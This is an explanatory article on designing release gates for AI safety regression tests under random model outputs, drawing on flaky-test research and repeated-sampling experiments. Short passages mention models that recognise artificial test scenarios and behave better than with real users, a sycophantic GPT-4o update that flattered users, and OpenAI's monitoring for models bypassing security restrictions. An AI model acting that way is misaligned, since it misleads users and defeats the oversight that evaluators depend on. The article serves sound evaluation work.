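# Making safety regression tests trustworthy when model outputs are stochastic

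## What a safety regression suite decides and how it can be wrong

A safety regression test checks whether a new version of an AI language model is less safe than the version it would replace. In software engineering, a regression occurs when a change breaks something that used to work. Language models change often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company shipped five major updates to its GPT-4o model in under a year, each combining many small training adjustments that had often been tested separately. An adjustment aimed at one behavior can affect another. For example, training a model to be more forthcoming about chemistry homework may also make it more forthcoming about poisons.

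The *baseline* is the version in use, and the *candidate* is its proposed replacement. Before release, the developer runs the candidate through a *safety suite*, a fixed set of prompts, scenarios and scoring rules. A *release gate* then turns the results into a decision to release, block or investigate. A *safety regression* occurs when the candidate behaves less safely than the baseline in some respect, and the gate should stop it.

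A gate for payroll software can be simple because the program either computes the right tax or it doesn't. Burns (2025) points out in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk on the development of Microsoft's Azure Copilot, that the result for a new language model is rarely that clear-cut. Some responses get better and some get worse, so the team has to judge from the aggregate whether anything has regressed.

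### From prompt to decision

Suppose a suite holds 1,000 prompts, most of them requests that a safe model should refuse or handle with care. The developer sends each prompt to the candidate ten times and collects 10,000 responses.

Next, a *judge* labels each response safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, a simple program or another language model, and it makes mistakes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had a language model sort responses to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full answers, with 20 responses to each request. With one judge, the responses of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, received more than one kind of label on 32% of the requests. With a different judge, the figure was 27.3%. A developer who upgrades the judge between two releases can therefore see an apparent change in safety that the candidate did not cause.

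Suppose the judge marks 95 of the candidate's 10,000 responses as unsafe, an observed *unsafe rate* of 0.95%. The baseline, on the same prompts with the same judge, had 80, or 0.80%. The candidate passes if the rule is "at most 1% unsafe". But if the rule compares it with the baseline, its unsafe rate is nearly a fifth higher, and somebody has to decide whether that is a real change or luck.

A threshold sets how much unsafe behaviour the developer will tolerate, but a model's unsafe rate could rise ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%, and stay under it. A comparison with the previous release would catch that jump, but it can miss a gradual increase. If ten releases in a row are each worse by a tenth of a percentage point, the rate rises by a full point without any single step looking alarming. There is a good case for a gate that applies both rules.

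A large regression in a small category can also barely change the overall rate of unsafe answers. If 20 of the 1,000 prompts concern self-harm, and the candidate goes from never answering those unsafely to doing so a quarter of the time, the overall rate rises by only half a percentage point. Results by category would make the regression obvious.

### How OpenAI reviews a release

A real release review includes several checks besides a suite like this one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, deployment to staff and deployment to the public. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

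Before staff may use a model outside its sealed research environment, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitors could catch it misbehaving. Some of these tests check for a particular failure, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay recorded work sessions from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to measure the model's general tendencies. Before a public release, OpenAI must also run more safety evaluations, carry out a new round of automated attacks on frontier models, and publish the results in a report called a system card. Outside testers examine the most capable models, and OpenAI reviews the alerts its monitors raised during staff use. The company can withhold the release if the evidence is insufficient.

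People make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Only some measurements count towards that decision. In its 2025 post, OpenAI separated "blocking" evaluations, which a candidate had to pass to meet the company's safety bar, from evaluations that mostly tracked progress. The blocking ones dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts) were mostly used for tracking. OpenAI promised in the same post to treat such behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Until a developer does that, it can still release a candidate after the suite has accurately measured a fault.

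OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) classes fixed test sets as a way to measure *known* risks. It lists them alongside monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing (hunting for bad behaviour).

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. For each possible next token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, and the software running the model converts the scores into probabilities:

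$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. The *temperature*, $T$, controls how much the draw favours high scores. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and at a high one it picks the others more often.

Suppose a model has two plausible first words for its reply to a harmful request. "I", which begins "I can't help with that", has a score of 2, and "Sure" has a score of 0. At temperature 1, the reply starts with "Sure" 12% of the time. At 0.7 that falls to 5%, and at 0.3 to about 1 in 800. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so a single draw near the start can determine whether the model refuses or gives full instructions.

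Real models do behave this way on some prompts. In Larsen's experiment, one request for harmful instructions produced three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full answers over 20 samples, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a seed is the number that starts the random draws). A developer who tried that request only once could have reported any of these three outcomes.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, which should make the output repeatable, and mostly does. But between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, still got different labels across the five seeds. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic and to the judge's own inconsistency.

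Running the whole suite at temperature 0 removes most of the noise, but if the product runs at temperature 1, the suite no longer tests the model as customers use it. The request in the example above, which gets a "Sure" 12% of the time in the product, would look perfectly safe.

### Four outcomes of a gate

The developer wants to know the true unsafe rate but can only estimate it from the number of unsafe outputs in a limited sample. A *confidence interval* is a range that shows how far off the estimate might be. The method used to compute a 95% interval would capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions of the same experiment.

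For the candidate's 0.95%, the interval runs from about 0.76% to 1.14%, so the data don't settle whether its true rate is under the 1% threshold. For the difference between candidate and baseline, it runs from about −0.11 to +0.41 percentage points. The candidate might be slightly safer than the baseline, or about half again as unsafe. (These figures treat all 10,000 responses as independent. A developer who wants to draw conclusions about prompts *like* these 1,000, and not just these 1,000, needs a wider interval, because ten replies to one prompt carry less information than ten replies to ten prompts.)

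A gate that works from such data can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | Gate passes the candidate | Gate blocks the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is no less safe than the baseline** | Correct release | False alarm |
| **Candidate is less safe than the baseline** | Missed regression | Detected regression |

*Power* is the probability of landing in the bottom right cell when there is a regression of a stated size. A power figure needs that size to be meaningful, because power varies greatly with it. Suppose the gate blocks only when the whole interval for the difference lies above zero. On the suite above, with a baseline at 0.8%, this gate raises a false alarm about 2.5% of the time when nothing has changed. It has about 80% power if the candidate's true rate has risen to 1.2%. If the rate has risen only to 0.9%, the power is about 12%, so the gate misses the regression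 about 88% of the time.

Under this rule, a developer can also make a candidate with a regression much more likely to pass by running fewer tests. If the developer sends each prompt once instead of ten times, the power to detect the rise to 1.2% drops from about 80% to roughly 15%. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence of safety when the test had little chance of detecting one. The number of runs needed depends on the baseline's rate, the smallest regression worth catching and the error rates the developer will accept.

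### Three reasons for a wrong pass

On release day a missed regression looks exactly like a correct release, since the suite passes in both cases. The miss can have quite different causes:

1. Chance: the fault was there but no sampled response showed it. A model gives dangerous dosage advice once in 50 tries, and the developer tried ten times.
2. Contamination: the result does not carry over to real use. The test prompts leaked into the training data, and the model learned to refuse those exact prompts but not rewordings of them.
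3. A blind spot: no test touches the fault. The candidate flatters users and endorses their bad ideas, and the suite has no test for that, which was OpenAI's position when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

Contamination covers more than leaked prompts. A model may recognise an artificial scenario as a test and behave better in it than it would with a customer. A file left over from one test may also change the result of the next.

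Running the tests more times reduces only the errors caused by chance. The dosage fault shows up once in 50 tries, so ten runs miss it 82% of the time, a hundred runs miss it 13% of the time, and three hundred almost never do. More runs don't help with the leaked prompts. The model refuses them all three hundred times, just as it did in the first ten runs, but still answers customers who word the request differently. More runs don't help with the blind spot either, because the suite has no prompt for it. In both of these cases extra runs do some harm, because they shrink the confidence interval around the wrong number, and a narrow interval looks like strong evidence.

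Unlike repeating old prompts, adding new ones widens a suite's coverage. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's reply and has the candidate write a new one. Each added conversation is a new situation, and the conversations look to the model much like ordinary use, so the method partly addresses both blind spots and test recognition.

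It does so only for reasonably common faults. In its experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, OpenAI's own example, has a little under a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a run of a million. Past conversations may also poorly predict what people will ask of a more capable model. For these reasons, OpenAI keeps its targeted and adversarial tests alongside the simulation.

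### Two ideas from software engineering

Programmers call a test that can both pass and fail on the same unchanged system a *flaky test*. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) compare flaky tests to tests of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. They note that a developer who sees an agent's test fail may be unable to tell whether the cause is a genuine defect or chance in sampling. The comparison is limited because an engineer can try to remove the randomness from an ordinary test, while a language model's randomness also affects the outputs its users receive.

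*Mutation testing* looks for faults that a test suite would miss. An engineer plants a small fault in a copy of a program (a *mutant*), runs the suite on it and checks whether any test detects the fault, then repeats this with many other faults. The share detected is the mutation score. Huo and colleagues list it among the established measures of a suite's adequacy for conventional software, but they find no widely accepted standard for testing agents. The counterpart for a language model would be a *degraded model*, a copy that its developer has deliberately made less safe in a known way. If a safety suite passes such a copy, it has a gap that the developer can look for.

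## Field studies of flaky tests in ordinary software

Software companies have been measuring flaky tests in ordinary programs for more than a decade. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's code changes too quickly for the company to test every change individually, and that very few of its tests ever fail. When real failures are so rare, accidental ones can outnumber them. Suppose each of 10,000 tests fails by accident once in a thousand runs. Every run of the suite then produces about ten false failures. If a change has really broken two tests, an engineer has to pick those two out of about twelve.

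### Causes and costs

*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) was the first extensive study of what causes flaky tests. Luo and colleagues searched the change logs of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts over 150 open-source projects, for messages containing "intermit" or "flak". They found 1,129 matches, which fell to 486 likely repairs of flaky tests after they removed irrelevant messages and duplicates. They examined 201 of these closely.

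They could assign a cause in 161 cases. In 74 of these, the test started a slow operation and did not wait properly for the result. For example, one test for the database HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server had answered. On a busy machine, the server sometimes hadn't answered by then. In another 32 cases, parts of a program running at the same time interfered with each other, and in 19 the result depended on which other tests had run. Only four cases involved random numbers. One of those tests failed only when a random byte was zero, about once in 256 draws. Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) found that improper waiting was also the leading cause in Microsoft's proprietary code.

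Of the 161 Apache tests, 126 were flaky when first written, and developers took 388 days on average to fix one. The sample includes only tests that developers eventually fixed, so it leaves out those they deleted or tolerated.

Language models that write tests can copy flakiness from existing ones. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, added a flaky check to existing database tests and asked two models to extend them. The models copied the check into two thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA, a commercial database, and half of those for the open-source MySQL.

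Google told Luo and colleagues that its test system recorded 1.6 million failures on an average day, and that flaky tests caused 73,000 of them (4.56%). That share probably understates the nuisance, because a test broken by a code change fails on every run until someone repairs the code, so one real fault can add many failures to the count. *A survey on how test flakiness affects developers* (2022) cites a 2019 survey in which 58% of developers had to deal with flaky tests at least once a month.

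Besides wasting time, false failures tempt developers to ignore later failures, some of which are genuine, as Parry (2023) notes in *Understanding and Mitigating Flaky Software Test Cases*. In 38 of the 161 Apache cases, the repair changed the program as well as the test, and nearly all of those changes fixed a real bug. So more than a fifth of these flaky tests had been failing intermittently at least partly because of a fault in the program. In Hive, a data-analysis system, several threads could alter the same table of settings at once and crash the program. The crash made several tests flaky, and presumably it could have affected users too.

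### From a label to a failure rate

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recounts that Harman and O'Hearn, drawing on their experience at Facebook, advised researchers that year to assume that all tests are flaky. On that view, it makes little sense to sort tests into flaky and reliable, and it is more useful to measure how often each test fails when nothing is wrong. In 2020, Facebook's engineers built a tool around this idea, the *probabilistic flakiness score*, which estimates the probability of such a failure for each test. The score measures only false alarms, so a useless test that passes whatever the program does would score perfectly.

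A test's failure rate also has to stay constant while someone measures it. *Assurances in Software Testing* separates tests whose chance of failing stays roughly constant from tests whose result depends on the state of the machine. Ordinary statistics apply to the first kind, and a simple check on the sequence of results (the turning point test) can show whether they look like independent draws. The remedy for state-dependent tests is to restore the whole machine to the same saved state before each test.

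Measuring the rate takes many runs, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) examines whether three language models can recognise flaky tests from the test code alone. The code was not enough for some kinds of flakiness, because the cause can lie in a helper function that the models never saw. The models' answers also changed from run to run, even at temperature 0.

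### Running the test again

The most common response to a suspicious failure is to rerun the test and accept it if any run passes. Luo and colleagues report that Google's system reran a failing test ten times and labelled it flaky if it passed at least once.

Suppose a regression makes a model's output unsafe in half of all runs. A gate that runs the test once blocks the candidate 50% of the time. With three runs, the chance of blocking depends on how the gate combines the results. The table also shows how each rule handles a test that fails in 5% of runs even though nothing is wrong.

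| Rule | Blocks the real regression | Raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Run once | 50% | 5% |
| Pass if any of three runs passes | 12.5% | 0.01% |
| Fail if any of three runs fails | 87.5% | 14.3% |

If $q$ is the chance that a single run fails and $k$ is the number of runs, then on the same data the lenient rule blocks with probability $q^k$ and the strict rule with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. The lenient rule almost eliminates false alarms but misses seven out of eight of these regressions.

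Ten reruns make the lenient rule far more lenient, because a test counts as a real failure only if it fails the first run and all ten reruns. The rule catches a fault that shows in half of runs only once in 2,048 attempts, and a fault that shows in 90% of runs only 31% of the time. It works well for a fault that makes the test fail every time, which an engineer checking payroll software can often count on, but it would have worked badly on the bug in Hive.

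### Quarantine

A team can also remove a flaky test from the suite, or keep it without letting its result block anything. Either change ends the false alarms immediately, but the test can no longer block a regression. Luo and colleagues report that developers are reluctant to do this because a flaky test may still find bugs.

Developers of a safety suite have a further reason to be reluctant to quarantine flaky tests. The prompts with unstable results tend to be those where the model is close to the line between refusing and complying, which is where a small change in the model has the largest effect. The model from the first section scores "I" at 2 and "Sure" at 0, so it begins its reply with "Sure" 12% of the time at temperature 1. If new training narrows the gap between the scores by one point, that rate rises to 27%. On a prompt where the gap was 8, the same change moves the rate from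 0.03% to 0.09%, which hardly any suite would detect. A developer who quarantines the first prompt for being flaky therefore loses the test that would have revealed the change.

### Fixing the seed

Randomness, a minor cause of flaky tests in the Apache projects, is the main cause in machine-learning software. In *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020) started from 345 projects built on four machine-learning and statistics frameworks and found 75 repairs of flaky tests in 20 of them. In 45 of the 75, the flakiness came from randomness in the algorithm itself, mostly during training.

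Developers fixed the random seed in 12 cases, so that the program draws the same random numbers every time. The privacy library PySyft had a test that trained a small network for six steps and checked that its error had fallen, which occasionally it hadn't. The developers fixed the seed, cut the training to two steps and required the final error to equal 0.18085284531116486. The test no longer varies between runs, but a harmless change in the order of the calculations can make it fail.

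A fixed seed can also hide a fault. If a fault appears with half of all seeds, a test with a fixed seed will either expose it or miss it on every run. Fixed seeds are common nonetheless. In *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022) identified 461 tests in 114 machine-learning projects that fail without their seeds. They regard fixed seeds as a workaround and tried to improve 42 tests by other means. Developers had accepted the new versions of 19 of these tests by publication.

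### Choosing a tolerance

A typical machine-learning test trains a model, measures its error and checks that the error is below some bound. The test can fail by accident if the bound is too tight and pass faulty programs if it is too loose. Adjusting the bound was the most common repair in the 2020 study, with 15 cases. The developers of cleverhans, a library of attacks on machine-learning models, raised one bound from 0.06 to 0.07 after seeing results slightly above the original bound.

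Developers usually guess how far to move a bound. *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) calculates it instead. The tool runs the test at least 100 times, fits a curve to the most extreme results, and finds the bound that a correct program will stay within in a chosen share of runs, such as 99.9%.

One test of a statistical sampling program required a measure of error to stay below 0.1, and it failed in 17 of 500 runs. The worst value in those runs was 0.15, but a later run could exceed it. The tool FLEX computed a bound of 0.2 for a 99.9% pass rate, and a million further runs confirmed the estimate. FLEX proposed repairs for 28 of 35 flaky tests from 21 projects. In the other seven, the existing bound was already looser than the one FLEX would have set.

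For nine of the 28, FLEX prescribed reruns instead of a new bound. If a test fails by accident with probability $p$, and the developer wants it to pass with probability $C$ when nothing is wrong, the number of runs is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log p} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With $p = 17/500$ and $C = 0.999$, three runs are enough. The test passes if any of the three passes, which is the lenient rule from the table above, and that rule would miss the regression that shows in half of runs 87.5% of the time. The formula contains nothing about missed regressions. FLEX takes it for granted that the program is correct and treats every failure as an accident.

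Xia, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *FASER*, put both kinds of error into the calculation. They planted small faults in copies of the program (mutants) and measured how often each possible bound would expose them. FASER then looks for the bound $\theta$ that maximises

$$\alpha\,p(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,f(\theta)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the estimated probability that the correct program passes, $f(\theta)$ is the average probability that the test detects a planted fault, and $\alpha$ sets the weight between them. The tool rejects any bound at which the correct program would pass less than 99% of the time.

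One of the researchers' examples is a cleverhans test that attacks a classifier and checks that the attack leaves less than 0.5 of its answers unchanged. In 100 runs of the correct program, that share never rose above 0.24, so a fault could weaken the attack considerably without failing the test. When the researchers changed a minus sign to a plus in the attack's code, the attack became weaker, but the share stayed under 0.5 and the test still passed.

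| Bound | Correct program passes | Average chance of detecting a planted fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, set by the developers | No failures seen | 77% |
| 0.29, chosen by FASER | 99% | 88% |
| 0.18 | 84% | 95% |

Moving from 0.50 to 0.29 is well worthwhile because it raises detection by eleven percentage points with at most one false alarm in a hundred runs. Moving further, to 0.18, raises detection by another seven points, but the test then fails one time in six when nothing is wrong.

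The developers had left that kind of slack in 23 of the 87 tests that Xia and colleagues examined. None of the 23 had failed by accident in the researchers' trials, so they would have had excellent flakiness scores. Yet one of them, in Facebook's dialogue software ParlAI, had a bound so loose that it detected none of the planted faults. Tightening the bounds on all 23 raised the average chance that a single run would detect a planted fault from 36% to 52%.

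### Repair

When it works, removing the cause of the flakiness reduces false alarms without making the test any less able to detect bugs. The HBase developers replaced the two-second pause with an instruction to wait until the server answered. Of the 42 Apache repairs of this kind, 23 eliminated the flakiness completely. All 20 repairs that only added or lengthened a pause left some flakiness.

Repairing flaky tests by hand is slow, and companies have begun to automate it. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang et al., 2025) describes a system at Uber, where over 6,000 engineers share a codebase of more than 100 million lines. The system runs a reported test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure and records which functions the program called. A language model then selects the relevant functions and proposes a repair, and the system runs the repaired test another 1,000 times. Over six months, FlakyGuard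 produced repairs for 47.6% of the flaky tests whose failures it could reproduce. Developers accepted 51.8% of those repairs, so about a quarter of the reproducible cases were fixed with an accepted repair.

A bad repair can stop a test from detecting the fault it was written to detect. Li and colleagues describe a test that checked whether a program made an update, which ran in the background and sometimes had not finished when the test ended. A language model given only the test's code generated a repair that accepted runs with no update. This would have stopped the false alarms, but the test would also have passed a program that never made the update. FlakyGuard, which had traced the calls into the program, instead made the test wait for the update.

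A test that can no longer detect bugs passes 1,000 runs as easily as a sound one, so the automatic check cannot distinguish these two repairs and a human reviewer has to. FlakyGuard also edits only test code. In the Apache sample, nearly a quarter of repairs changed the program too, usually to fix a bug, and FlakyGuard has no good repair for such cases.

### What carries over to language models

In ordinary software, flakiness is usually a defect to remove. But when a language model gives dangerous dosage advice once in 50 tries, customers get that advice too. A gate that reruns the prompt until it gets a safe reply discards the very failure the test is meant to find.

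Safety suites also have ordinary flakiness, particularly when they test agents. A simulated website may start too slowly, or a request to the judge may time out. Such a failure usually carries no information about safety, and rerunning the test is reasonable. The gate therefore has to distinguish runs that broke down from runs that produced an unsafe response. It can replace the breakdowns, but it should keep every completed response, safe or unsafe. It should also count the breakdowns, because if the candidate times out much more often than the baseline on some task, its behaviour may have changed. It may be getting stuck in a loop, for example, and discarding those runs would hide that.

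The machine-learning tests are a closer model for a safety suite than the Apache tests, because they compare a measured quantity with a bound based on many runs. Huo and colleagues call for similar tests for AI agents that check the distribution of results over repeated runs. They note that general-purpose testing tools do not natively support such checks.

The bound has to come from the baseline, though, because FLEX fits its bound to whatever program it is given. A developer who refitted the bound to each new candidate would accept every regression as normal. For example, if the unsafe rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, FLEX would compute a bound that 1.2% comfortably meets.

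The strict rule, "fail if any run fails", suits a prompt to which the baseline never responds unsafely, but it doesn't work for a whole suite. With 1,000 prompts, three runs of each and a baseline unsafe rate of 0.8%, even an unchanged copy of the baseline would produce about 24 unsafe responses, and the gate would block it every time. A usable gate has to compare how often the baseline and the new model fail, so the developer needs to know how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary.

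## Experiments that run the same safety prompt many times

Larsen measured this variation by running the same prompts on the same models repeatedly, changing only the random seed and the temperature. The prompts were 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Four small open models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, responded to every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, then labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or full answers.

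Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. The table shows how often labels changed ("flipped") across the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

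These percentages depend on the number of runs as well as on the model. If a request gets an unusual label once in 20 runs on average, the chance of seeing a flip is 23% within five runs and 64% within 20. So a developer who adds runs will find more unstable prompts even if the model hasn't changed.

The flip rate also depends on the labels. Larsen found that, on average, 24.9% of requests flipped under the three-way labels. Counting partial answers as unsafe lowered this to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. More than half of the apparent instability therefore came from responses switching between refusing and partly answering.

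Much of the remaining instability came from requests about copyright, such as requests to reproduce a passage from a book. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 of these. On 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen suggests that the models' training was clear on self-harm but less clear on whether copying text counts as harm. A suite without copyright prompts would probably give much more consistent results than Larsen's.

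A model could refuse often and still be unstable. Qwen 3 had the highest refusal rate (92.5% of responses), yet 27.7% of its requests flipped, while Gemma had the lowest refusal rate (78.5%) and the fewest flips (18.4%). More flips did not mean more unsafe answers either. Full answers were least common at temperature 1.0, where flips were most common, though Larsen suspects that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to be useful.

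### Why a gate should not use the majority label

Larsen also estimated how many samples a developer needs per prompt. For each request to Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen treated the most common label among all 20 responses as correct and checked how often a smaller sample gave the same label. One response matched 92.5% of the time, three matched 95.1% and ten matched 97.8%. At a fixed temperature, one response matched 98.7% of the time at 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones.

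These figures are somewhat too high because each small sample came from the same responses that determined the correct answer. The larger problem is that a majority label describes what a model usually does, while a release gate should depend on how often the model responds unsafely. If a model answers a request unsafely once in 20 times, its majority label is "refusal", and Larsen's method would count the unsafe response as a sampling error even though it is the only evidence of the fault.

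Suppose a baseline model has a 5% chance of giving an unsafe answer to each of 1,000 prompts, and a candidate model has a 10% chance. The table shows how many prompts a developer would expect to mark unsafe by majority vote.

| Runs per prompt | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 |

With one run, the count reflects the true rates. As the number of runs increases, the count moves further from those rates, until a baseline that is unsafe 5% of the time looks almost perfect. A gate should count every response instead. Three runs of the baseline would then give about 150 unsafe responses out of 3,000, which is the correct 5% and a more precise estimate than one run gives.

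Users can also repeat a request. Larsen calculated that, for combinations of model and request that produced at least one full answer, someone who kept asking would typically need two attempts to get one. Copyright requests probably account for many of these cases. A test that fixed the seed or the temperature would miss such answers, but users could still get them.

### Three runs against a hundred

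*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counted failures across every response. Broadwater adapted the method from electronics, where engineers stress components to make them fail sooner. Four models received 90 prompts from the AIR-BENCH safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. In the first phase, each model answered every prompt three times at temperature 0. In the second, it answered 100 times at temperature 0 and fewer times at two higher temperatures.

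After three runs, two of the models looked nearly equal, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scoring 0.989 out of 1 and Google's Gemma 3N E4B scoring 0.978. After 100 runs, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences in reliability.

The extra runs alone can't explain this result, because at the same temperature three runs have the same expected failure rate as 100 and only give a less precise estimate. Part of the discrepancy comes from the scoring, because the first phase gave half marks to a response that helped only partly or never explicitly refused. But applying the same scoring to the 100-run data gives about 0.92 and 0.88, still well below the original scores. With 270 responses per model in the first phase, chance is unlikely to explain the remaining difference, so some other condition probably changed between the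 phases.

The comparison between the two models also depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Responses counted as failures | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Harmful, or no explicit refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, which is a fault but poses little danger. Gemma was worse under every definition of failure, but the same responses made its risk 2.5 times or 11 times GPT-OSS's, depending on the definition. A developer has to choose the definition before comparing two versions, because otherwise that choice can determine the result.

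Repetition is better suited to finding which prompts can fail at all. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, counts a test case as failed if any of several runs ends in an unsafe action. The share of failed cases rose for every model as the researchers added runs, and it could not have fallen, because a new run cannot remove an earlier failure. Many of the vulnerable cases failed within the first few runs, while a smaller group failed only after rarer sequences of events. A developer can use this count to find weak spots, but a fair comparison between baseline and candidate requires the same number of runs for each.

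### Numerical differences at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a model doesn't choose tokens at random, but its responses can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this variation to the way servers group requests. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

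The cause is rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down. Adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last few. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different scores on a quiet server and a busy one.

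Such differences matter most when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose "I" scores 2.0001 and "Sure" scores 2.0000. A rounding error that reverses their order barely changes the probabilities at temperature 1, where each token has about a 50% chance. At temperature 0, which always selects the highest-scoring token, the same error changes the first word from "I" to "Sure". A developer who chooses temperature 0 to avoid chance can therefore still get results that depend on the server's workload in borderline cases.

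Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, isolated this effect by sending the same safety prompts at temperature 0 in batches of different sizes. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, 0.51% of safety labels changed. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that 17 were real and the rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected estimate is about 0.16%, but it rests on one reviewer's judgment. In a wider test of 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39%.

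These rates are far lower than Larsen's 5% to 12% at temperature 0, partly because Larsen used three labels and counted a prompt if any of its five responses received a different label. Larsen's figures also include inconsistency in the judge.

Small effects can shift a result on a small set of prompts. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, in plain text and in disguised characters. When they repeated the runs at temperature 0, only 12% to 58% of responses matched word for word. Only 1.0% to 4.3% of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts changed, and changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Still, the gap between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests moved by one to six percentage points. A gate that blocked any five-point change in this gap could block an unchanged model.

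Engineers can remove the effect with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this software, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' responses were identical. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts that had seemed sensitive to batch size, and 22 changed label with ordinary software but none did with the fixed order. The fixed-order software is slower. In Thinking Machines' trial with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with ordinary software took 42 with an improved version of the fixed-order software.

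If the product runs on the same software, this improves the test, because users get the behaviour that the developer tested. If only the test machines use it, the test results vary less, but customers' answers still vary with the load. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing with the batch settings and software that the product will use.

### The judge

Judge noise is different from noise in the model because users never see it. Removing it always improves the test.

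An experimenter can isolate the judge's inconsistency by giving it the same text more than once. Larsen had some such data by accident, because many responses at temperature 0 were identical. The judge gave different verdicts on 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses. At least nine of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5 flipped at temperature 0 therefore flipped only because of the judge. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

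*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found much more inconsistency on a harder task. Two OpenAI models acted as judges, choosing the better of two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the judge's majority choice for that question. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the majority choice in a quarter of the cases tested, and setting its temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. Yagubyan deliberately picked close contests, so the figures are more relevant to borderline answers than to flat refusals, where a judge should do much better.

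Majority voting is a reasonable remedy when a judge labels the same response inconsistently, because the majority of ten labels is a better guess than any single one. This reasoning doesn't apply to ten responses from the model under test, since each is a different outcome that a user could get.

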